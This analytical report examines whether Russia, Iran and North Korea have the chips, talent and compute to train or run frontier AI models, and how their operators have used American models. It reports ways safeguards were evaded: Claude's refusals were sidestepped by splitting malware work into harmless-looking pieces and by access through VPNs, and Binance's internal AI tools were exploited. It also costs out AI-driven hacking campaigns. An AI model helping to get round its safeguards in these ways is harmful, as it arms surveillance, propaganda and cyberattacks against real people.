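A large training cluster is hard to hide because an enemy can find its building, power supply and cooling equipment on satellite images. A drone with a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting damage, because fire, smoke and loss of cooling destroy equipment beyond the blast. Data centres outside Russia are vulnerable too. Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon later said it could not restore access to the data at two of them. A state under sanctions may need years to replace lost chips because it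 cannot buy new ones as easily as Amazon can.

Air defence helps, but Russia does not have enough to cover such a large country, an analyst at Eurasia Group told the Associated Press. Spreading the chips over many sites makes each one a less attractive target, but also makes a single large training run slower and more difficult. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the company's three supercomputers are independent and can stand in different places. This made them easier to move, but it also means that Yandex's largest single cluster is probably Chervonenkis, with 500 H100-equivalents.

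Model weights are much easier to protect than data centers. Sber's 702-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary hard drive at one byte per parameter, and copies can be stored in many places. An air strike can therefore delay a state's next training run, but the state can still use any model it has already trained or downloaded, as long as enough chips survive to run it.

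## Iran and North Korea

The United States and Israel bombed one of Iran's main AI centres in April 2026, six months before Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's. Iran had far less computing power than Russia, and North Korea probably has even less. There is no sign that either country has trained a model near GPT-4's level. People working for each government still use AI, mostly models that foreign companies built.

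### Iran's chips

Most public claims about Iran's AI hardware come from Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology. *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*, an announcement by CISTC, a government body for scientific cooperation, quotes Afshin as saying that his office had spent a significant part of its resources on GPUs in the Iranian year 1403 (March 2024 to March 2025). Twelve universities and nearly 20 companies had already connected to a shared platform. ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025) reports that Afshin promised in August 2025 that all the GPUs would start running in early October. These are official claims, and officials do not seem to have published the number or type of chips they bought.

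Iran's AI budget gives a rough ceiling on how many chips it could buy. The country set aside $115.6 million for AI research and development in early 2025, $100 million of it as loans, according to IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*, which cites the state broadcaster Press TV. At $30,000 each, that would have bought about 3,900 H100s. At double that price, which is plausible for smuggled chips, it would have bought about 1,900, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in under two months. But the money also had to pay for servers, networks and research at many institutions, so a few hundred H100-equivalents is a more realistic guess. The armed forces may have more.

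Sanctions affect the number and quality of chips. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian developers "end up relying on smuggled chips and second-tier solutions", and that their models are impressive but small. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) adds that isolation limits Iran's access to skilled people, and that heavy state control stifles private AI companies.

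### The national AI platform

Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. It combines a GPU cluster with language models and other AI software. Officials told Biometric Update that it uses open-source technology and domestic infrastructure, so it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes involved, said the platform does not use any foreign company's models over the internet.

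The platform most likely runs foreign open-weight models with extra training in Persian, rather than models that Iran built itself. Afshin described the strategy as using and localising successful global models, according to CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*. Many Russian products similarly adapt foreign models to Russian.

Afshin also announced plans for a large Persian language model, but the published accounts don't give its size. Sharif's president, Massoud Tajrishy, said in April 2026 that the university had been training Persian models for two years and served hundreds of companies, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*. He did not say how large the models were or whether they started from foreign weights.

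A lack of chips would not stop Iran from training a small model from scratch. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8×10^22 FLOP, or eight days on 300 H100s. But such a model would be far weaker than the ones Iran can download. The National notes that foreign models are also getting better at Persian, so the main reason to train one at home would be independence.

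### War and electricity

The government had planned to release the finished platform in March 2026, but the war with the United States and Israel began on February 28. On April 6, an air strike hit Sharif's information technology centre. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. State media said the data centre supported the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). An Associated Press team visited the site, where a professor said all the university's web services were down.

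The damage to the building is well established, but it is unclear whether AI chips were lost. Ten weeks later, Afshin claimed that recent investment had greatly strengthened the country's computing infrastructure, according to *Iran ranks among world's top 14 countries in AI knowledge creation* (2026). Most of the chips may have been elsewhere, or Afshin may have been describing what the government had bought rather than what still worked.

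Iran also had an energy crisis before the war, but a cluster of the size discussed here needs little electricity by national standards. Its 1,900 H100s would draw about 1.3 megawatts, or perhaps 3 with their servers and cooling. Unplanned blackouts are a bigger problem than total supply because they interrupt training and can damage equipment, but generators could cover such a small load. The threat of another strike is harder to deal with. The war was still unresolved in October, when a senior Iranian official threatened data centres and AI facilities elsewhere in the region, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official vows to hit cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

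### How Iranian operators use American models

Iranian operators have still used much better models than Iran could train. The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators got around this with VPNs and foreign phone numbers.

Two units linked to Iran's domestic security agencies together ran 16 accounts. One used Claude to build a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. The other, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Three state propaganda bodies used Claude to plan campaigns, invent personas and write posts, in six languages, that seemed to come from independent voices.

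Another operator compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The handbooks listed the names of American personnel, taken from photo captions, along with ship and aircraft transponder codes and known flaws in ships' communications equipment. All of it came from public sources, so Claude mainly saved the operator time. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

Claude's refusals only partly hindered one malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. The resulting code included a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

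In February 2026, Google reported that the Iranian hacking group APT42 had used Gemini to debug malicious tools and invent believable personas for phishing, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*. OpenAI had reported in 2024 that another group used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment.

Recorded Future concludes that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and more productive but did not give it fundamentally new ones. One of its examples is a malware campaign against Iranian activists in January 2026. The researchers who found it saw clear traces of AI in the code, but judged that AI had not made up for the attackers' lack of technical understanding.

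### Does Iran run open-weight models?

*Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, an analysis by Hamdi Malik that The Washington Institute published in November 2026, argues that Iran and its proxies increasingly use open-weight models for warfare, repression and propaganda. But its opening cases come from Anthropic's report and so involve Claude, a closed model. Malik treats them as a sign of how Iran "may be deploying" open-weight models where no company can watch. Similarly, Leeron Walter, an executive at a data protection company, told Fortune that Iran could download Llama or DeepSeek and run them locally, but this doesn't show that it has done so.

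The inference is still strong. Iran has the chips to run at least some of these models, a good reason to avoid American monitoring, and a national platform that apparently already uses open models. Mali, a poorer state, has done something similar. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to design a mass-surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, which runs it on local models. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but this did not affect the finished system.

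The lack of documented Iranian cases is weak evidence that there are none, because outsiders rarely see what happens on a private machine. Researchers find traces of AI in Iranian malware, such as emojis in a program's error messages, but these usually don't show which model wrote the code.

| Iranian use | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, domestic surveillance, research on naval targets | Claude | direct; Anthropic saw the activity |
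| Debugging malicious tools, phishing personas | Gemini | direct; Google saw the activity |
| Writing parts of several malware programs | mostly unknown | indirect; traces in the code |
| Face recognition | FindFace, a Russian product | leaked company records; use against the January 2026 protests very likely |
| Guiding drones and missiles in the 2026 war | unknown | Iranian claims from before the war; no confirmation |
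| Open-weight models on Iranian machines | unknown | inference, except for the platform's stated use of open-source technology |

### North Korea's access to AI

Much less is publicly known about North Korea. United Nations sanctions have banned the sale of machinery and electronics to the country since December 2017, which covers chips and servers. North Korean scientists publish papers on machine learning, but such research may need only one graphics card, so the papers reveal little about the country's ability to train a large model. Renting chips abroad through a front company would be easier to conceal than importing them, but it is unclear how much North Korea does this.

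North Korea's use of commercial models is better documented. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) lists employment fraud by North Korean operatives among the main cases in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. The operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning salaries for the government. North Korea had run this scheme for years, but had needed people with good English and programming skills. With a chatbot, less qualified people could pass the interviews and do the work.

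*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts also believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive victims. This is plausible, since hackers from other countries do both, but it is a general judgement about the hackers rather than a finding about a particular attack.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

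Binance says its investigation found an intrusion that lasted months. The attackers used a fake recruitment process and a tampered download for software developers, then exploited Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). This account comes from the victim, which has an interest in making the attack look sophisticated.

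The AI tools in Binance's account were its own, so even if the account is accurate, the attack did not require a North Korean model or North Korean AI chips. A cybersecurity expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* sees the theft as a sign of the risks of poor AI security in the workplace. A company's AI tool often has access to many internal systems, so an intruder who controls it gains that access too, while the company pays for the computing power.

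Criminals have also used AI models at their victims' expense. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes through which customers access a model and are billed for it. A state could do the same even if it lacked chips of its own.

The theft also shows that money is not North Korea's main obstacle to training a model. At $30,000 each, $6.3 billion would buy 210,000 H100s, more than twice Nesov's guess of 96,000 for training Claude Fable 5.0. But North Korea could not spend it that way, because it would have to launder the cryptocurrency, find sellers willing to break sanctions on an enormous scale, and power a data centre that satellites could easily spot. The earlier formula for waiting times treats every obstacle as a smaller budget, so it works badly for a country that has the money but cannot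 buy the chips.

### Old harms and new ones

Iran and North Korea both use AI far more capable than anything they can build. The harms investigators have documented so far are mostly familiar ones, including phishing, propaganda, spying on dissidents, job fraud and theft. AI lets fewer or less skilled people carry them out, and do so faster. Restricting the chips the two countries can buy would have prevented few of these cases, since the operators relied on foreign companies' computers.

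Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Malik places the group in territory held by the Houthis, Iran's allies. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had also built simulation software that works offline, so closing its accounts did not end the project.

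Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses, including plans to adapt bird flu to mammals. It does not name the countries or claim that the scientists meant harm, so the cases are not evidence about Iran or North Korea in particular. The bird flu researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models because the company's safeguards blocked such work on its stronger ones. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in the report involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model. The harms seen in 2025 and 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what either state could do with a downloaded model that matches Mythos Preview.

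## The compute needed to run models

How much a state could do with a downloaded model at the level of Mythos Preview depends on how many copies it can run and how fast they work. Running a copy requires enough chips to hold the model's weights in memory and calculate with them. For the largest open-weight models, a single copy can take several servers.

### Fitting the model into memory

A chip calculates quickly only with numbers in its own memory, so a state first needs enough memory for every parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but the selection changes from token to token, so the chips have to hold them all. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the calculation is

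2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

1.4 terabytes / 80 gigabytes = 17.5

so 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could just hold the weights, with almost no room left for work.

In practice, Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), in which the cloud company Hyperstack describes running the model on its own chips. Moonshot keeps parts of the model at higher precision, so its files take up 1.56 terabytes and need at least 20 chips to hold them. Hyperstack also split every layer equally among the chips, which works for K3 with 16 or 32 chips but not with 20 or 24. Sixteen H100s have too little memory, so it used 32.

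Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to run a model. SGLang is a free program for running language models, and its guide *Kimi K3* lists 16 H200s or eight of the newer B300s as enough to run that model. The guide also lists 32 of Huawei's Ascend cards as enough, so a state under American sanctions does not strictly need Nvidia chips.

The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. In K3, these results take about 27 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed block for each task, according to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) by LMSYS, which publishes SGLang. Hyperstack's 32 chips could hold 49 requests at once, but only 140,352 tokens of text among them, or about 2,900 tokens each.

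An AI agent needs far more than that, because it keeps its instructions, earlier steps and tool outputs in its context. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on several models. The median request on DeepSeek V4 Pro contained 88,000 tokens. Hyperstack's cluster had room for only one agent of that size. A better set-up would fit several. Hyperstack left about 10 gigabytes per chip unused, and LMSYS's method of dividing the stored text among eight chips holds 7.9 times as much.

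### Why many tasks run more cheaply together

Processing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations for K3. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, 32 H100s could process about 150,000 tokens per second, but Hyperstack measured 5.8 tokens per second for a single user.

The difference arises mainly because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory and exchange results, and their arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Hyperstack's four machines also exchanged results over ordinary Ethernet, which is slow. Reading a prompt is much more efficient because the chips can process all its tokens in parallel.

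Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by running many tasks at once, since the chips can fetch a weight once and apply it to all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 newer chips running Kimi K2.6, a smaller model. The rack's total output rises until about 870 users share it when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, but only until about 130 do when prompts are 25,000 tokens long. An owner with enough work to fill a rack therefore pays much less per token than one with a single task.

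### How many agents 1,000 or 10,000 chips can run

DeepSeek has published a day of production figures for its V3 and R1 models, which are about a quarter of K3's size. Its chips wrote 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The fleet averaged 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, as yfgit2012 (2025) reports. That gives

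168 billion / 86,400 seconds / 1,814 chips ≈ 1,070 tokens per second per chip

and at 21 tokens per second, each chip was serving about 51 conversations.

Other measurements suggest that this rate is realistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,800 output tokens per second per chip on H100s, and the vLLM project, a rival to SGLang, reports 2,200 on H200s. Both figures come from tests at full load, while DeepSeek's is a full-day average that includes reading prompts.

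K3 uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's models, so an H100 running it equally efficiently would serve about 18 short tasks. The number could be as low as nine, because H100s have to convert K3's 4-bit weights to 16 bits before calculating with them.

A chip can serve far fewer users still when each is running a long agent session. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports that a B200, one generation newer than the H100, processed 6,192 tokens per second in the replayed coding sessions when each user received 30 tokens per second. Almost all of the tokens processed were input. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, so the chip wrote roughly 29 tokens per second, enough for one agent.

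| Model, chip and type of work | Tasks per chip | On 1,000 chips | On 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 on H800s, short conversations | 51 | 51,000 | 510,000 |
| Kimi K3 on H100s, short tasks, if equally well tuned | 9–18 | 9,000–18,000 | 90,000–180,000 |
| Kimi K3 on B200s, long agent sessions | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Kimi K3 on H100s, long agent sessions, Hyperstack's set-up | 1/32 | 31 | 312 |

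A skilled team would probably be able to keep a few hundred long-running agents working at once on 1,000 H100s, fewer than on 1,000 B200s, because a B200 has more than twice an H100's memory and memory bandwidth. A fleet could have more agents in progress than are working at any moment, because agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs to finish.

The last row reflects poor software as well as old hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* gives 11,814 tokens per second per chip for Nvidia's newest system in the comparison and 70 for the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it assumes a speed for each user that the H200 apparently cannot reach. Quilici and colleagues point out that nobody has put much work into tuning K3 for the H200's generation of chips. On DeepSeek V4, the H200 is competitive in performance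 per dollar as long as few users share it. A state with old chips might therefore do better with a somewhat weaker model that runs well on them.

Chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls lose less performance in inference than in training. The H20, made for the Chinese market, does 15% as many operations per second as the H800. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), H20 servers running DeepSeek-R1 generated about 710 tokens per second per chip, a quarter of the H100 figure. The H20 test used prompts twice as long, which if anything lowered its result. The speed of generating text depends mostly on memory speed, which Nvidia did not reduce.

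### From training to inference

A developer trains a model once but has to run it for as long as anyone uses it. DeepSeek's service ran on 1,814 chips, which is about 43,500 chip-hours a day, so in about 64 days it used as much chip time as V3's training run (2.788 million chip-hours).

Reasoning increases the compute needed for each answer, and users cannot turn off K3's reasoning. When Hyperstack raised the effort setting from low to high on a simple word problem, the model generated 184 reasoning tokens instead of 54 and gave the same answer. On hard problems the extra tokens often help, and an owner with spare chips can generate them for every task.

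Agents use even more. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and estimates that this comes to about a million written tokens per employee per day. It estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10 times a year, while the world's capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size is growing 3.4 times a year. Both rates are rough, because nobody knows how large the models behind the demand are. Capacity may be growing faster for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it grew 4.6 times over the past year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute, evidently because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

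All this favours the owners of large fleets of chips, who can run more agents, give each one more time to think, and have several attempt the same problem. scaling01 gives the example of a hypothetical war between the United States and China, in which having a million of the latest chips rather than only older ones would matter a great deal, even if the two countries' models scored equally well. According to scaling01, K3 also needs more tokens than the best American models to reach the same result, a difference that ordinary benchmarks do not measure.

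Large fleets also help build the next model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them, so much of the training consists of inference. Producing synthetic data takes inference too.

Mid-tier states are far behind in compute. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it ships as much compute every twelve hours as the highest estimate of what all of Russia has.

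### Falling prices and smaller models

However, the price of running models at a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 talk, puts the fall at 10- to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months.

These are mostly market prices, which also fall when chips improve or sellers accept lower profits. A state with a fixed stock of chips benefits only from better models and software. For such a state, the better guide is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for open models, which is about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, a stock of chips that can run 300 agents today could run 8,100 equally capable agents in three years.

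Much of the gain comes from smaller models. According to scaling01, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 130 times as many as Phi-4. Phi-4 later matched GPT-4's score on Epoch AI's index.

Better software adds to this, and much of it is free. LMSYS raised K3's speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens per second by rewriting the low-level code, and to 423 by having a small model predict several tokens ahead for K3 to check. It published the methods, but tuned them for the newest chips.

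The best open-weight models are getting larger. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Kimi K2.5 and uses more than three times as many for each token. A state that always switches to the newest model may therefore gain capability without being able to run more copies, while a state that needs only a fixed level of capability can run more copies every year.

### What an attack run costs

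AISI calculated the cost of its simulated network attacks, in which a model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

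AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. A cheap attempt is also worth less if the model gets stuck early, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did. All these amounts are still far less than a hacker's salary.

A state that runs the model itself must supply the chip time. The table applies SemiAnalysis' measurements for K3 on the B200, at 50 tokens per second per user, to attempts of 100 million tokens.

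| Chips | One attempt | A million attempts on 1,000 chips | A million attempts on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 7 chip-hours, $12 | 10 months | 29 days |
| H200, as measured | 397 chip-hours, $485 | 45 years | 4.5 years |

Even on the badly tuned H200s, 32 chips would finish one attempt in about half a day and ten attempts in five days. A model that succeeds once in ten tries, as K3 did on AISI's network, would have a 65% chance of at least one success in that time. The compute needed for inference therefore hardly matters to an attacker who wants to break into one particular ministry or power company. But attacking every poorly defended company in a large country could take a million attempts, which would take months on 1,000 new chips and decades on 1,000 old ones.

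Speed can matter even for a single attack. An attempt of 100 million tokens includes roughly 470,000 tokens written by the model, if the proportion matches that in the coding sessions. Writing them takes 22 hours at Hyperstack's 5.8 tokens per second and 18 minutes at LMSYS's 423. Defenders who notice an intruder have far more time to respond to the slower attack.

### Lambert's argument and the reply

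Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) that the cost of inference makes powerful open-weight models less dangerous than many people fear. Using a model like Mythos Preview requires the weights, the tools that let it act as an agent, and the chips and software to run it. Lambert guessed that Mythos Preview had about 8 trillion parameters and that serving such a model would take roughly 100 H100s, at about $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. Most people who could download the weights would be unable to assemble the resources to run them, so an open model of this kind would mostly strengthen the best attackers.

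The estimate of 100 chips is reasonable for a model with 8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 50 H100s. K3 needs nearly twice as many chips as its parameter count suggests, and the same ratio here would bring the total to nearly 100. Open-weight developers have come close to Mythos Preview with a much smaller model. GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters, and Anthropic believes it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Compressed to 4 bits, its weights would take up 372 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight H100s, though compression might make the model somewhat worse.

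Software is no longer much of an obstacle either. Moonshot offers an agent program, Kimi Code, to go with K3, and SGLang and vLLM supported the model on the day Moonshot released the weights.

Chips are also easy to rent. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for its 32 H100s. It had K3 running 52 minutes after it began setting up the machines, at a total cost of about $55. Even Lambert's $10,000 a day comes to $3.7 million a year, which would deter a teenager and many criminals but no government with a serious hacking programme.

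Sanctions make renting harder for Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a front company can open an account as easily as any other business. A company that rents out bare machines is less likely to notice misuse than one that sells access to its own model, because the customer supplies the weights and the provider does not normally see the prompts. Compute can also be stolen, as attackers have done with stolen API keys. Hijacked home computers would be much less useful for a model like K3, because their internet connections are too slow to split its layers between them, but each could run a small model alone.

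Chips are much harder to rent or steal in large numbers. At Hyperstack's price, 10,000 H100s would cost $480,000 a day, or $175 million a year. A provider would probably look closely at an unknown customer who wanted that many, and would notice if thieves took them. If demand for tokens keeps outgrowing supply, spare chips will also become scarcer and more expensive. Lambert's argument is therefore weak for a state that wants a few dozen agents but fairly strong for one that wants 10,000.

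### Uses that depend on a large fleet

Using a model to advise a weapons programme takes very little compute. If 100 scientists each used a DeepSeek-sized model as heavily as Meta's employees use their models, they would need the processing power of about five H100s, based on the rates LMSYS measured. That is fewer H100s than it takes to hold the model in memory. Writing malware and planning an intrusion take similarly little compute.

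Propaganda and surveillance need more chips but are still within reach. By DeepSeek's figures, 1,000 H800s could hold 51,000 conversations at once. Reading text takes less compute than writing it, which helps governments monitoring their citizens. If 90 million people each sent 50 messages a day, at 100 tokens per message, about 800 H100s running a DeepSeek-sized model could read all 450 billion tokens each day. A model with 3 billion active parameters, which is enough to flag messages for a closer look, might need fewer than 100.

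A shortage of chips would seriously limit operations that need thousands of long-running agents at once, such as a campaign to search all widely used software for flaws and exploit them before developers can repair them. A state could still search slowly with fewer agents, but developers would repair many of the flaws before it found them. Defending a whole country's software takes many agents for the same reason, so states with few chips may find it easier to attack than to protect themselves.

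AI research depends even more on a large fleet of chips. A state that wanted agents to improve its own models would need chips to run the agents and more to run the experiments they designed, which would leave fewer for training. It might also need the same chips for its army, civil service and economy. A state with 1,000 H100s could give its best hackers and weapons scientists all the AI help they could use, but it could not automate much of its other work with models of K3's size.

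## Talent, data and engineering knowledge

A state with enough chips still needs clean training data, engineers who can keep the chips working together for months, and researchers who can tell which methods are worth a long training run. Technical reports on large training runs give an idea of how difficult this is, though most come from companies with many times the compute of Russia, Iran or North Korea.

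### Keeping the chips in step

Most large training runs are synchronous. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start the next batch together. One failed chip can stop thousands of others while engineers find the faulty machine, replace it and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

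At the largest companies this happens several times a day. The Llama 3 figures in the table come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job at ByteDance, a Chinese company.

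| Training job | Chips | Interruptions | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | not given | up to 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | about 9 a day | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% after a redesign |

With 100,000 chips, Meta needed ten minutes to recover from each failure, so it lost more than half its time. It then redesigned the system so that when one group of chips restarts, the others keep running.

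A mid-tier state would not need anything so elaborate. Meta's job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a 90-day run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, on 1,300 chips in about 160 servers, would stop about 34 times, or once every 2.7 days. Losing an hour at each stop would add about a day and a half to the run, while losing a whole day each time would extend it from three months to four.

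Many interruptions to training are easy to fix. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 chips in which restarting the training processes fixed 73% of failures, although the share was only 23% in 19 large jobs at ByteDance. Broken parts are a bigger problem for a country under sanctions. The most common hardware failure in training one Chinese model was in the optical modules that link machines by fibre, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). A buyer of smuggled chips therefore needs spare network parts as well as spare chips.

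The worst faults are silent data corruptions, in which a chip returns a wrong number and training continues with no error message. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped in value. If such faults made up the same share of interruptions as at Meta, the 90-day run would have about two of them.

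People cause many of the other interruptions. Wan and colleagues show a job on 1,000 chips that started 28 times in ten days. At Meta's rate, it would have been interrupted about three times. Some of the restarts followed faults, but engineers also stopped the job to change the algorithm or make the code faster. In ByteDance's largest jobs, the engineers' own code caused 47 of 92 failures of three common types. For running a cluster of this size, skill at debugging matters more than having a very large team.

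### What a team of thirty can do

The American company Arcee had 30 employees when it trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days and committed $20 million, according to VentureBeat. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens, which required about 1.3×10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. That is about a fifteenth of GPT-4's training compute.

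Arcee had a lot of outside help. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI prepared all the pre-training data and Prime Intellect managed the cluster. Arcee also used a modified open-source training program. Its engineers still had to try successive versions of the PyTorch software to find one that ran well on the new chips, and firmware updates only gradually fixed recurring chip faults. Partway through training, the engineers changed how the system mixed documents because they feared that long ones were appearing in too many consecutive batches.

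Good engineering also gets more work out of the chips. At the efficiency assumed for GPT-4, training Trinity Large would have taken about 430 H100s for 90 days. If a B300 is twice as fast as the previous generation, as VentureBeat reports, Arcee used about 3.5 times that much hardware. This is partly because very sparse models are hard to run efficiently, though sparsity saves compute in other ways. By the earlier formula, a state that needed 3.5 times as many chips as the leader for the same work would wait 11 months longer for a given capability.

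DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Doing this with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, at the speeds measured on H100s, would occupy about 370 chips for 90 days, nearly as many as the training run should need. A small model could do the rewriting with much less compute, but somebody would still have to choose the pages and check the results.

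### Tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning requires environments, each made up of tasks, a sandbox where the model can work on them, and a grader that scores the results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained with 147 environments. Its developers built most of these themselves, drawing on their experience in finance and machine learning. The environments contained 2.2 million tasks, but training used only about 30,500 because the system favoured tasks on which the model was making progress. Getting the model to learn from the environments took significant work.

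Models can now do some of the engineering work. *AREX-2* (2026) uses a teacher model that reads a public code repository, works out what it measures, and writes a task, a sandbox and a scoring script. This method suits programming, and probably hacking, since a program can check whether an exploit worked. A biological weapons programme would have to grade the model's advice with slow experiments or expert opinion, because no script can check whether a virus will grow in a flask.

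### Emigration and institutions

Russia has lost many of the people who could do this work. Kiselev, an economist writing for Carnegie in July 2026, says that war, sanctions and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists have widened Russia's technological gap. Some of Russia's most successful technology entrepreneurs now work abroad. Kiselev's examples include the computing provider Nebius and Plata, a digital bank growing quickly in Latin America, whose founders all came from the Russian bank Tinkoff.

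Emigration harms an industry more than it harms a single project, which may need only a small team, as Arcee did with 30 people. Russia evidently still has at least two capable teams, at Yandex and Sber, but Iran and North Korea have not shown that they have any. An Iranian engineer with the right skills could earn far more abroad. North Korea prevents most of its specialists from leaving, but they have little chance to learn on a large cluster.

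Kiselev blames Russia's weakness in AI mainly on its institutions. In 2016, the MIT historian Loren Graham told Russian officials and executives that their country had often developed new technologies but always failed to commercialise them. "You want the milk without the cow," he said, and by the cow he meant property rights, political competition and independent courts. Kiselev sees little change since then. Research spending has hardly moved as a share of GDP since 2010, and shares in VK have lost over 80% of their value in five years despite state support.

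Sanctions helped Iranian technology companies in the 2010s by keeping foreign competitors out, and Iran soon had its own versions of Amazon and Uber. Members of the elite then seized the successful businesses. The founders could not defend themselves in court, and many gave up.

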